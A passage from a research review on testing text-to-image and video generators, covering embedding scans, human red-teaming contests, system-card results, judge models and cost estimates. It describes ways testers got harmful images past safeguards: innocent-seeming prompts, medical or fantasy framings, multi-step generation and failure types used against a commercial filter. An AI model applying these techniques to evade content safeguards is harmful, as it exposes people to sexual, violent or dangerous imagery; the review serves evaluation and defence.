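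A predictor that uses the generator's embeddings also cannot distinguish prompts that the encoder confuses. If "few cups" and "many cups" have identical embeddings, the predictor must give them the same estimate, even if the system always draws many cups. BERT processes the words themselves, so it could in principle learn that only the "few" prompts fail.

Some related predictors use more than the prompt. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (Kim and Mills, 2026) uses both the prompt and the starting noise to choose a promising starting point. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) makes its predictions after the first denoising steps and reports correlations above 0.7 with several measures of image quality. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses the generator's internal state partway through generation. The last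 two methods can detect problems that arise in the generator, but they must start generating every picture they assess.

A predictor that uses only the prompt still needs generated pictures for training. PQPP required 40,800, and *Naïve PAINE* used 100,000 for each generator. At November 2026 prices, 100,000 pictures from Nano Banana 2.1 would cost about $3,400, and 100,000 four-second clips from Veo 3.1 would cost about $80,000. The low correlations across generators in PQPP suggest that a developer would have to generate a new training set for each new model. After training, prediction takes little compute; the *Naïve PAINE* predictor takes less than two milliseconds per pass on a workstation graphics card.

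Hong and colleagues calculate two warning signs from CLIP's text encoder, without training pictures. The entropy of each token indicates how likely the picture is to lack a requested concept, and attention in the first layer indicates how strongly the encoder ties an attribute to its object. These signals complement a trained predictor, but they can't reveal errors that arise only in the generator.

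The table below summarizes what each test can catch in principle. No one appears to have compared all three on the same prompts.

| Failure | Search for similar pairs | Reversed search | Trained difficulty predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder confuses two prompts with different meanings | Yes | No | Sometimes, if it reads the words themselves |
| The encoder separates the prompts, but the generator draws one wrongly | No | No | Yes, if the training ratings include similar errors |
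| The prompt has no close neighbour in the corpus | Only if newly written pairs cover it | Only if the tester writes a rewording | Yes, if it resembles the training prompts |
| The reference model misses the difference in meaning | No, unless another check replaces it | No, and it can cause false alarms | Possibly, since it needs no reference model |
| One wording works much worse than another with the same meaning | No | Yes, if the embeddings are far apart | Yes, if the training prompts include such wordings |
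| The output is stereotyped or harmful but matches the prompt | No | No | Only if the training ratings cover stereotypes or harm |

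## Comparison with human red-teaming

In human red-teaming, people type prompts into the finished system, look at the results and use them to revise their next prompt. They can therefore notice harmful pictures that match their prompts, which an embedding scan misses. Developers usually recruit specialists for this before a release, and researchers have also run open contests.

### A public contest

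*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round of a contest that ran from July to October 2023. Participants looked for prompts that seem innocent but lead to harmful images. For each prompt, the website showed up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without revealing which system made each image. Participants who found a harmful image submitted it, named the type of harm and rewrote the prompt to describe the image plainly, so "sleeping horse in ketchup" might become "dead horse in blood".

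Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted images. The participants tried 12,087 different prompts and submitted 1,518 images from 1,240 of them. One participant tried about 7,161 prompts, more than half the total, while the median participant tried seven. The range of the results therefore depends heavily on one person's ideas, although Quaye and colleagues analyzed only a sample of that person's prompts.

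Five professional raters checked each submission. The table compares how many images the participants and the raters assigned to each type of harm. An image can have more than one type.

| Type of harm | Participants | At least one rater | At least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
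| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 38 |

The raters confirmed most of the sexual images but almost none of the stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and they note that the 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Participants also faced no penalty for rejected submissions, so some may have submitted doubtful cases.

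In about 1,070 cases, fewer than three raters called the image safe, but many of the prompts weren't safe either. The contest was looking for safe prompts that produced unsafe images. Only about 470 cases, or about one for every 26 prompts tried, had a prompt that at least three raters called safe and an image that fewer than three called safe.

Automated safety classifiers also labelled the submissions, and their labels differed from the raters' majority verdict on 41.4% of the prompts and 13.6% of the images, usually because they marked as safe something the raters considered unsafe. They missed 69% of the unsafe prompts and 14% of the unsafe images. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because participants submitted only prompts that had produced an image they considered harmful. On test items with known answers, the raters themselves correctly labelled 92% of the images and 82% of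 the prompts.

### Testing before release

Developers publish much less about their own red-teaming. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) is the oldest and most detailed of the accounts discussed here. Testers in nine countries checked more than 15,000 outputs of the video generator between September and December 2024. They found that medical or fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content, and OpenAI then added protections. They made some of the prohibited videos in several steps, using one output as the starting material for the next. A scan that compares single prompts can't find weaknesses that take several steps to exploit.

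OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) again describes external testers, who covered subjects such as sexual content, extremism, self-harm, political persuasion and the use of real people's likenesses. It doesn't give the number of testers. OpenAI turned thousands of prompts from targeted red-teaming into an automated test, in which the safeguards blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category.

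Google's accounts are shorter. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* mentions specialist internal and external teams. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) says that specialists from outside the development team red-teamed that video model and that automated red-teaming complemented their work, but it gives no results.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards for image models focus on automated tests. The only human testing described in the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* is a bioweapons expert's review of pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes no human red-teaming, though some may have taken place.

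OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) also compares prompts from people with prompts from a machine on the same system, the image generator built into GPT-4o. One test used thousands of conversations by external red-teamers, another used synthetic conversations based on OpenAI's policies, and a third used prompts that reflect real-world use. The table shows how often the system produced an unsafe image or refused an acceptable request. "Filters" are the checks on prompts and images, and "refusals" are cases where the chat model itself declines.

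| Source of the requests | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, filters and refusals | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, filters and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The human and synthetic results are similar overall, as OpenAI says, but human requests for erotic content got past the filters about three times as often as synthetic ones (2.9% compared with 1.0%, in sets of 364 and 927 examples). The real-world prompts produced the most unsafe images. One possible reason is that OpenAI had already adjusted its safeguards to what the red-teamers found. If so, the red-teamers' prompts would make the system look safer than it is.

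### Cost

Quaye and colleagues' raters spent about five minutes on each example. At five ratings for each of 1,518 images, rating took more than 600 hours, or about three minutes per prompt tried, not counting the participants' time. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the ratings would cost about $12,700. Generating 12 images for every prompt would add about $4,900 at the November 2026 price of Nano Banana 2.1. The total is about $1.45 per prompt tried, while embedding a caption costs a few millionths of a dollar.

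Most of this difference disappears if each failure has to be confirmed. If the same raters checked both images of a MultiMon pair as thoroughly, each pair would cost about $17. With 80% of pairs failing, as in the 2023 labelling study, each failing pair would cost about $21, compared with about $37 for each innocent prompt with a harmful image in the contest. The two kinds of failure aren't equivalent, and counting apples takes less time than judging harm, so MultiMon's real cost would probably be lower. But in both cases people's time costs far more than the search or the images.

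Red-teaming also requires participants and raters to look at disturbing pictures. Quaye and colleagues gave participants advice and resources for dealing with this, and hired raters who had access to support.

### What each approach finds

People can recognize a harm that no one has defined in advance. About half of the contest's submissions used no deliberate strategy that the participant could name, and others used strategies that weren't on the organizers' list. For example, some participants exploited the fact that the generators didn't account for religious rules, or noticed that they depicted African and Asian landmarks less well than European and North American ones. Cosine similarity wouldn't reveal either problem.

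The embedding scan is better than human red-teaming at finding dull errors. A contestant looking for shocking pictures has no reason to try "a shelf with few books", and anyone who did might not notice that the shelf was too full. The scan compares every pair of captions in its corpus, including many that nobody would think to test. Most of the errors it finds are harmless in themselves, but they can affect many ordinary requests.

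Contestants and MultiMon both found that generators often ignore words such as "not" and "nothing", which is MultiMon's most reliable type of failure. Both approaches can miss patterns that appear only across many pictures. OpenAI looked for such patterns by generating 20 images for each prompt that described a person without giving a gender, and found that 79% of the people in GPT-4o's pictures of individuals were male.

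### Severity and cultural knowledge

Embedding similarity doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. "A sky with no clouds" and "a patient with no injuries" may both be embedded close to their opposites, but the second error could matter much more. A language model can sort pairs by subject, as Tong and colleagues did for self-driving, but some judgements need specialist knowledge. The expert who reviewed pictures from Images 2.0 decided that a few were accurate enough to help a novice with a harmful task, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability.

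People from one culture can also overlook what would offend or mislead people from another, and an open contest doesn't by itself produce a diverse group of testers. Quaye and colleagues estimate from visits to their contest's website that 57.5% of participants were in North America, 20.7% in Asia, 12.9% in Europe and 7.3% in Latin America, with very few in Africa or Oceania. They responded by planning a campaign in sub-Saharan Africa.

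Both of MultiMon's corpora are in English. Captions in other languages are easy to add, but the reference model must understand those languages well enough to recognize differences in meaning. Zhou and colleagues still needed two speakers to confirm each pair of dialect words. The scan can help people with the relevant knowledge find more failures, but it still depends on their knowledge.

### Repeating a test after an update

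A scan gives the same result every time if the encoder, reference model and corpus stay the same. This makes it a good test of a new encoder but a poor test of other updates. If a developer improves only the generator or the safety filter, the scan returns the same pairs, so the tester has to generate pictures to see whether anything has changed.

A contest is hard to repeat because participants will have different ideas next time. Quaye and colleagues also used public services whose models and filters could change during the contest, and they advise against using the results to rank systems. But developers can save the prompts and run them again.

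OpenAI used a fixed set of adversarial prompts to compare two versions of Images 2.5 with Images 2.0. Unsafe images got past the safeguards for 1.09% and 1.41% of prompts with the new versions and 1.64% with the old one. None of these differences was statistically significant. A fixed set also becomes less informative if developers adjust their safeguards to it, so they still need people to look for new weaknesses.

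### Using both together

People can use a scan to decide where to look. Tong and colleagues used MultiMon's failure types to find prompts that got past a commercial image generator's safety filter, with under ten minutes of human work. They don't report how long this would have taken without the failure types, so the test shows that the types can be useful but not how much time they save.

For a larger test, a developer could give the failure types the scan found to subject experts. A doctor might ask where ignoring "not" would make a medical illustration dangerous, and a teacher might ask the same about pictures for children. Their prompts will often be longer and less predictable than those a language model writes from the same description.

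People can also find the first examples and use a program to produce more. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) introduces *Seed2Harvest*, a method for expanding a culturally diverse set of adversarial prompts written by people. It argues that sets written only by people are often small and unbalanced, while purely synthetic ones lack realistic detail and creative strategies. According to three automated classifiers, the expanded prompts succeeded on average 31%, 36% and 12% of the time, rates comparable to those of the original prompts. Classifiers and people often disagreed in the contest, so a human check would make this result more convincing.

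A tester could also use the contest's data to measure how many harmful images result from erroneous agreement. Each submission pairs an innocent-looking prompt with a plain description of the picture. The tester could embed both with the text encoder of the Stable Diffusion version that produced the image, then check whether they are more similar than prompts and descriptions taken from different submissions about the same subject. If they were much more similar, the encoder would be a likely cause. This would take only a few thousand passes through the encoder.

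No one appears to have run an embedding scan and a human red team on the same system. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o is the closest comparison, but its automated prompts came from written policies. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same budget, use the same raters, and count mismatches and harms separately. It should also count types of failure, because a program can write hundreds of prompts that illustrate a single type.

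The overlap would give a rough idea of how much both approaches miss. If the scan finds A types, people find B and both find C of the same ones, a standard estimate of the total is

N ≈ A × B / C

With 14 types from the scan, 10 from people and 4 in common, the estimated total is 35 types. The two approaches would have found 20 of these and missed 15. The formula assumes that a type found one way is no more or less likely to be found the other way. Because the scan and people are good at finding different things, the overlap would probably be small and the estimate too high.

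### Whether published failures help defenders or attackers

Tong and colleagues argue that tools like MultiMon help developers more than attackers. An attacker needs only one failure and gains little from finding more, while a developer has to find them all. Developers can also scan their users' prompts, which outsiders can't see. Finally, attackers tend to discover weaknesses anyway, so it is better to disclose them early and let developers fix them.

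The contest gives some support to the last point, because its participants also found that generators ignore negation. However, it began after the first version of the MultiMon paper appeared in June 2023, so some participants may have already known about the problem.

The first point is less convincing, because a developer must also fix what the tool finds. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of fixing each of 14 published types of failure, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. An attacker with the same list then has a good chance of finding one that still works, even though the developer has fixed nearly all of them.

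Publication also doesn't ensure that developers fix the failures. Most of the CLIP prompts that Tong and colleagues tried on DALL-E 3 still failed, even though the prompts were public before its release. This is only weak evidence against their argument, because OpenAI may never have tried to fix those failures, most of the prompts describe harmless scenes, and the test didn't compare them with unpublished prompts.

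Tong and colleagues sent their results on the safety filter to Midjourney before publishing them. They chose a closed system partly because its developer could update it and withdraw the old version, whereas the developer of an openly released model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Quaye and colleagues published their prompts but not the results for each system, partly to avoid pointing attackers to particular weaknesses.

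The argument is therefore strongest for hosted systems whose developers hear about a failure first, because they can block harmful results with a filter while they work on the encoder or generator. For open models, publishing a failure type still helps the people who build the next version, but attackers can use it against the current version as long as copies remain in use.

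## Comparison with methods that generate and judge outputs

Having people check images costs more than generating them, so many testers now use another model to check the outputs. This model can catch errors that start in either the encoder or the generator, but it also makes mistakes.

### Judges that check the prompt

*TIFA* (2023) scores an image using questions that a language model generates from the prompt. A vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. For "a table with few cups", the questions might be "Is there a table?" and "How many cups are on the table?" In VQAScore, a simpler method, the only question is whether the image shows the prompt, and the score is the probability of the answer "Yes".

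Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, combine the two ideas. Their judge answers one question for each of the N objects, attributes and relations in the prompt, and the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right answers:

score = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

One missing detail lowers this score sharply. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63. The method ranked a picture that people had labelled correct above one they had labelled incorrect 94.5% of the time, against 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for *TIFA*'s method. It is less reliable for estimating a success rate. Its average score for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 44.6, but people found only 31.0% of the pictures fully correct.

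Recent judges have error rates of around 8% to 9% on simple questions. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a judge disagreed with people on 9% of 120 images about whether the generator had left out an unwanted concept, a question close to MultiMon's negation failures. For video, *VTR-Bench* compared the answers of Qwen3.8-27B with the majority verdict of three people on 2,000 yes/no questions about 100 generated clips, and they differed on 7.85%. With 20 questions per clip, the judge would get every answer right for only about 20% of clips if its errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult clips, which would raise that share. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2026) reports an 8% error rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on only 50 questions of one type.

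People also disagree with one another. In *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026), which tests how generated videos express emotion, two people gave the same label 78% to 86% of the time, while the judge matched the reviewed human labels 85% to 93% of the time. These figures don't show that the judge is more accurate than a person, because reviewed labels contain fewer mistakes than one person's first answers.

A 9% error rate matters more when the generator rarely fails. On GenEval, an older benchmark of short prompts, people accepted 96.7% of the pictures that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made from prompts rewritten by a language model. A judge that was wrong about 9% of both good and bad pictures would reject 11.7% of these pictures, and about three-quarters of those it rejected would be correct.

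A judge can also become less accurate as generators change. Kamath and colleagues found that scores from GenEval's judge, which combines an object detector with CLIP, were within about three points of human scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with the original prompts. They attribute this to newer pictures looking different from those the judge can handle. The GenEval scores that Spingarn and colleagues report for recent generators may therefore be too low, though this matters less when they compare two versions of the same generator's pictures.

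### Judges that look for harm

A harm classifier assigns an output to categories such as sexual or violent content, usually without checking whether it matches the prompt. Error rates can vary widely between classifiers. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested three on 400 generated images labelled by two people, who settled their disagreements by discussion. The error rate was 10.8% for the Moderation API service, 26.5% for a classifier from earlier research and 41.0% for Stable Diffusion's safety checker. A classifier that does well on average can still do poorly on particular harms. When participants in *Going PLACES* (2026), a red-teaming project in the Global South, submitted images they considered harmful, the classifier ShieldGemma 2 detected violent ones most easily and sexual ones least easily. Its categories often differed from the participants' own.

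Classifying harm in video seems harder. In *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) tested how well models sort 535 AI-generated clips into six harmful categories and one safe category. Average accuracy across the categories was 59.1% for GPT-5.4, 58.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 76.7% for the researchers' own system. GPT-5.4 recognized 90.8% of the safe clips but put only 28.3% of the abuse clips and 16.4% of the misinformation clips in the right category. These figures exaggerate how much harm the models miss, because labelling a violent clip "abuse" counts as an error even though the model recognized harm. The researchers also found many wrong labels in the dataset's training clips, and they don't report that people checked every test label.

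SafeLens saves time by running a fast classifier first and using a slower model only when the classifier's confidence is below 90%. On a validation set of real videos, the fast classifier handled 67.4% of clips by itself and classified 94.9% of those correctly. The same approach would suit a judge that checks prompts.

### A test of 27 failure types

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested generators and judges on the same pictures. They studied users' complaints, identified 27 types of failure and wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each. Five image models then generated more than 3,750 pictures, and a person labelled whether each one showed the failure its prompt was meant to provoke. The table shows the percentage of pictures without that failure for some of the types that resemble MultiMon's.

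| Failure type | FLUX.1 [dev] | SD 3.5 | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour on the wrong object | 93.3 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 40.0 |
| Tense and aspect | 57.7 | 42.3 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 23.1 |
| Spatial relations | 50.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| Negation | 25.0 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 46.4 |
| Counting | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 27 | 51.0 | 40.1 | 30.6 | 24.3 | 21.1 |

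The newer models nearly always put colours on the right objects, but none did better than SDXL on negation. FLUX.1's lower score for negation could be chance, since there were fewer than 30 prompts per type. The prompts are also demanding. One is for a busy park without trees, grass, children or animals, and a single tree would presumably count as a failure. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary requests.

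To judge a picture automatically, the language model Llama 3 writes a question suited to the type of failure, such as how many apples there are. A vision-language model answers it, and Llama 3 compares the answer with the prompt. Hayes and colleagues found that for some types of failure, vision-language models were more likely to approve a picture if they were also given the prompt. A neutral question is therefore safer than one that reveals the prompt, such as whether the picture shows few apples.

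On prompts that some generators drew correctly and others didn't, this judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore. Across all 27 types, the three vision-language models tested were right 74% to 77% of the time. But a judge that rejected every picture would have been right about 67% of the time, because 67% of the pictures had a failure, averaged over the five generators.

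The paper also reports near-human accuracy for counting and for long text, but every generator scored 0% on both, so a judge that rejected every output would be perfectly accurate. The 67.4% comparison required at least one success per prompt, so it should have excluded both types. Either the paper's description of that comparison is incomplete or its labels are inconsistent.

### Searching for the smallest failing concept

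A prompt about a park without trees or children can go wrong in several ways, which makes the cause hard to isolate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, start with single objects and add one attribute at a time. Their vocabulary has 758 objects and 437 attributes, and a language model removes implausible combinations. The search then works as follows:

1. Generate 25 pictures of an object, such as a dog.
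2. Ask a vision-language model multiple-choice questions about each picture, with similar objects or attributes as the wrong options.
3. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, record a failing "slice" and skip all longer prompts that contain it.
4. Otherwise, add one attribute, as in "jumping dog", and repeat, up to two attributes.

Skipping the longer prompts saves most of the work. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search covered 439,467 of about 7.36 million possible combinations. Skipping longer prompts assumes that extra attributes never make a prompt easier, which is usually reasonable, though the researchers note that "a red strawberry" can be easier to draw than "a strawberry". A small network, trained on the results so far, also predicts which combinations are likely to fail, and the search tries those first. This found failures among combinations with two attributes roughly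 twice as fast.

The search found 247,430 failing slices in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Of these, 162 were single objects, 113,418 had one attribute and 133,850 had two. It found more in SDXL Turbo (439,942) because that model passed more of the simple prompts, so the search went on to more complicated ones. The totals therefore don't show which model is better. The researchers tried only selected cases on newer models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, and FLUX.1 rarely drew a square camera. An embedding scan would find these failures only if the prompts involved, such as "pink tomato" and "red tomato", had very similar embeddings.

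Some of the slices probably result from the judge's errors. It agreed with people on 96% of objects but only 84% to 86% of attributes (the figure varies within the paper). If it wrongly rejected one particular attribute half the time, a generator that drew the attribute perfectly would score about 73%, the average of 96% and 50%. Every slice with that attribute would then count as a failure. Repeating the generation wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake each time.

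To look for causes, Chen and colleagues counted how often each object and attribute appeared in a million samples from Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data. The ones that failed were less common on average, which suggests that scarce data is one cause. It can't be the only cause, since "badminton" and "sensor" failed although they were fairly common. Nobody tested the link by adding examples and retraining the model, so the evidence is only correlational.

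### Concepts that generators leave out

The search above finds only failures that its vocabulary can express. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, let a network find the concepts instead. They took 10,000 real images with captions and had four generators draw a new picture from each caption. The image encoder DINOv2 turned the real and generated pictures into vectors, and a sparse autoencoder rewrote each vector as a combination of a few concepts from a learned list of 32,000. For each concept k, they compared its average strength in the two sets:

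δ(k) = σ(mean strength in generated pictures − mean strength in real pictures)

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), so δ = 0.5 when the averages are equal. They call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1, which requires a difference in strength of more than 2.2, and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. The values of δ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.41 with those for PixArt and 0.46 with those for Kandinsky. Rare concepts tended to have larger differences, which fits the *Failure Atlas* result.

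A suppressed concept isn't necessarily an error. If a caption doesn't mention the bird feeder in its photograph, a generated picture without one is still correct. Because the method compares pictures with pictures, it is better at revealing a generator's general tendencies than its failures to follow prompts. Bohacek and colleagues also acknowledge that it misses concepts that DINOv2 or the autoencoder represents poorly, and that 10,000 images may be too few for rare ones.

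### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Main source of error | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding scan | The encoder barely separates two prompts | The generator's text encoder | The generator may still use the small difference | None |
| Question-based judge | A particular output probably doesn't match its prompt | The outputs and prompts | The judge misreads the picture | Every output it checks |
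| Harm classifier | A particular output probably belongs to a harmful category | The outputs | Unclear categories and unfamiliar kinds of harm | Every output it checks |
| Hand-written test of 27 types | How often known types of failure occur on hard prompts | The outputs and human labels | Few prompts per type | About 750 per generator |
| Search over objects and attributes | The smallest prompt in its vocabulary that often fails | The outputs, plus training data to study causes | The judge repeats the same mistake | About 11 million for the full search of SD 1.5 |
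| Sparse autoencoder | Which visual concepts are rarer or commoner than in real images | The outputs and real images with captions | Captions that don't mention the concept | 10,000 per generator |

Unlike methods that inspect outputs, the embedding scan points to the text encoder as a possible cause of a failure, but it cannot confirm that the failure occurs. Methods that inspect outputs can confirm it and also work on closed systems, but their judges may share some of the generators' weaknesses. Hayes and colleagues found that vision-language models had many of the same types of failure, although less often. If a text encoder fails to distinguish quantifiers, the generator could therefore draw too many cups, and a judge with the same weakness could miss the error.

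The 11 million pictures in the *Failure Atlas* search would cost about $374,000 at the price of Nano Banana 2.1, although the researchers ran open models themselves. Finding a limited number of failures costs much less. Among combinations with two attributes, they found the first 10,000 failing slices after testing about 12,500 combinations, which took 31 pictures per failing slice. That figure excludes the 3.4 million pictures the search had already used for simpler prompts.

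### Cost per confirmed failure

In the labelling study by Tong and colleagues, 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline pairs failed. Finding 100 failing pairs would therefore take about 125 MultiMon pairs (250 images) or about 490 baseline pairs (980 images). At $0.034 per image, generating them would cost $8.50 with MultiMon or $33 with the baseline.

The full cost also includes the judge and the people who confirm its verdicts. Suppose a tester wants n confirmed failures, and a person looks at both outputs of every pair that the judge rejects. The cost of each confirmed failure is

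C = S/n + 2(g + j)/(pr) + h · [1 + (1 − p)f/(pr)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the cost of setting up and running the scan, or zero without one.
- g and j are the costs of generating and judging one output.
- h is the cost of a person's check of one pair.
- p is the share of pairs that really fail.
- r is the share of failing pairs that the judge rejects.
- f is the share of correct pairs that it rejects.

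If a judge is wrong about 9% of images and its errors are independent, it accepts both images of a correct pair 0.91² ≈ 83% of the time, so f is about 0.17. It misses a pair with one wrong image when it accepts both images, which happens 0.09 × 0.91 ≈ 8% of the time, so r is about 0.92. The table also uses these values for video because the judge in *VTR-Bench* had a similar error rate.

The other assumptions are $0.006 to judge an image, $0.02 to judge a clip, $0.50 for a check by a person (90 seconds at $20 an hour) and $500 for the scan, which is mostly an engineer's time. The generation prices are November 2026 prices for images from Nano Banana 2.1 and four-second clips from the two video models. The second and third rows exclude the $500 for the scan.

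| | Images | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating and judging one pair | $0.08 | $0.60 | $1.64 |
| 100 confirmed failures from flagged pairs | $63 | $134 | $276 |
| 100 confirmed failures from baseline pairs | $129 | $405 | $958 |
| Unscreened failure rate at which the scan stops paying, for 100 failures | 3.5% | 12.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, for 1,000 failures | 24.9% | 52.1% | 66.0% |

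The last two rows come from setting the cost with a scan equal to the cost without one. If p₁ is the failure rate of flagged pairs, the scan stops paying when unscreened pairs fail at a rate of

p₀ = 1 / [1/p₁ + rS / (n · (2(g + j) + hf))]

Above this rate, unscreened pairs fail so often that it is cheaper to generate outputs for them than to scan first. At the baseline failure rate of 20.5%, a tester who wants only 100 failures would save money by skipping the scan for images and for the cheaper video model. With Veo 3.1, the scan saves about $180, and it would still save money if more than about 45% of flagged pairs failed. For 1,000 failures, the scan saves money in all three cases. If the scan adds no cost, for example because the developer has already run it on the same encoder, it saves money whenever flagged pairs fail more often than unscreened ones.

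These results depend heavily on the 80% figure, which may not hold for video or for current image generators, and just as much on the prompts. On GenEval, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures. At that rate, a pair with one picture per prompt fails only about 6.5% of the time, so screening could avoid much of the generating and judging, provided that flagged pairs still failed far more often. On *GenEval 2*, whose prompts combine three to ten objects, attributes and relations, the best generator got only 35.8% of pictures fully right. At that rate, about 87% of pairs would fail without any screening, which is more than MultiMon achieved.

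The cost per confirmed failure can also be low when the judge is poor. If the judge missed half of all wrong images, the cost for flagged image pairs would rise only from $0.63 to $0.72 per failure, but the tester would never see almost half of the failing pairs.

### A combined procedure

A tester could combine the scan, a judge and human checks as follows:

1. **Scan.** Embed users' prompts, or a varied corpus, with the generator's own text encoder and rank the pairs by similarity. For a closed system, use an open encoder and expect more false alarms.
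2. **Screen.** Have a language model confirm that the two prompts in each pair require visibly different outputs. Remove near-duplicates, name the types of failure and write new pairs for each type.
3. **Generate a sample.** Choose pairs at random within each type and generate several outputs per prompt. Do the same for some prompts drawn at random from the original corpus.
4. **Judge.** Ask narrow questions about the content, such as how many cups there are, without showing the judge the prompt. Run a harm classifier on the same outputs.
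5. **Check the judge.** Have people label a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected outputs, for each type of failure and each new generator.
6. **Estimate what the scan missed.** Use the random prompts to measure how often the system fails on prompts that the scan didn't flag.

Step 5 has to include accepted outputs, because checking only the rejected ones can't show how many errors the judge missed. With both samples, the tester can correct the judge's overall result. If r and f now refer to single outputs, the true failure rate is approximately

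(share rejected − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the judge rejects 12% of outputs, with r = 0.91 and f = 0.09. The corrected failure rate is then 3.7%, but it would be 6.0% if f were 0.07. When failures are rare, a small error in f changes the estimate a lot, so people rather than the judge should label the outputs from the random prompts.

For step 6, suppose a scan flags 1,000 of 100,000 prompts and 500 of those fail. People then check one output for each of 500 random unflagged prompts and find 15 failures, or 3%. At that rate, about 2,970 of the 99,000 unflagged prompts would fail, so the scan found about 14% of all failures. The 95% confidence interval for the 3% rate is 1.8% to 4.9%, which puts the share of failures found between about 9% and 22%. Generating the 500 extra pictures would cost $17, or $140 for clips from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.
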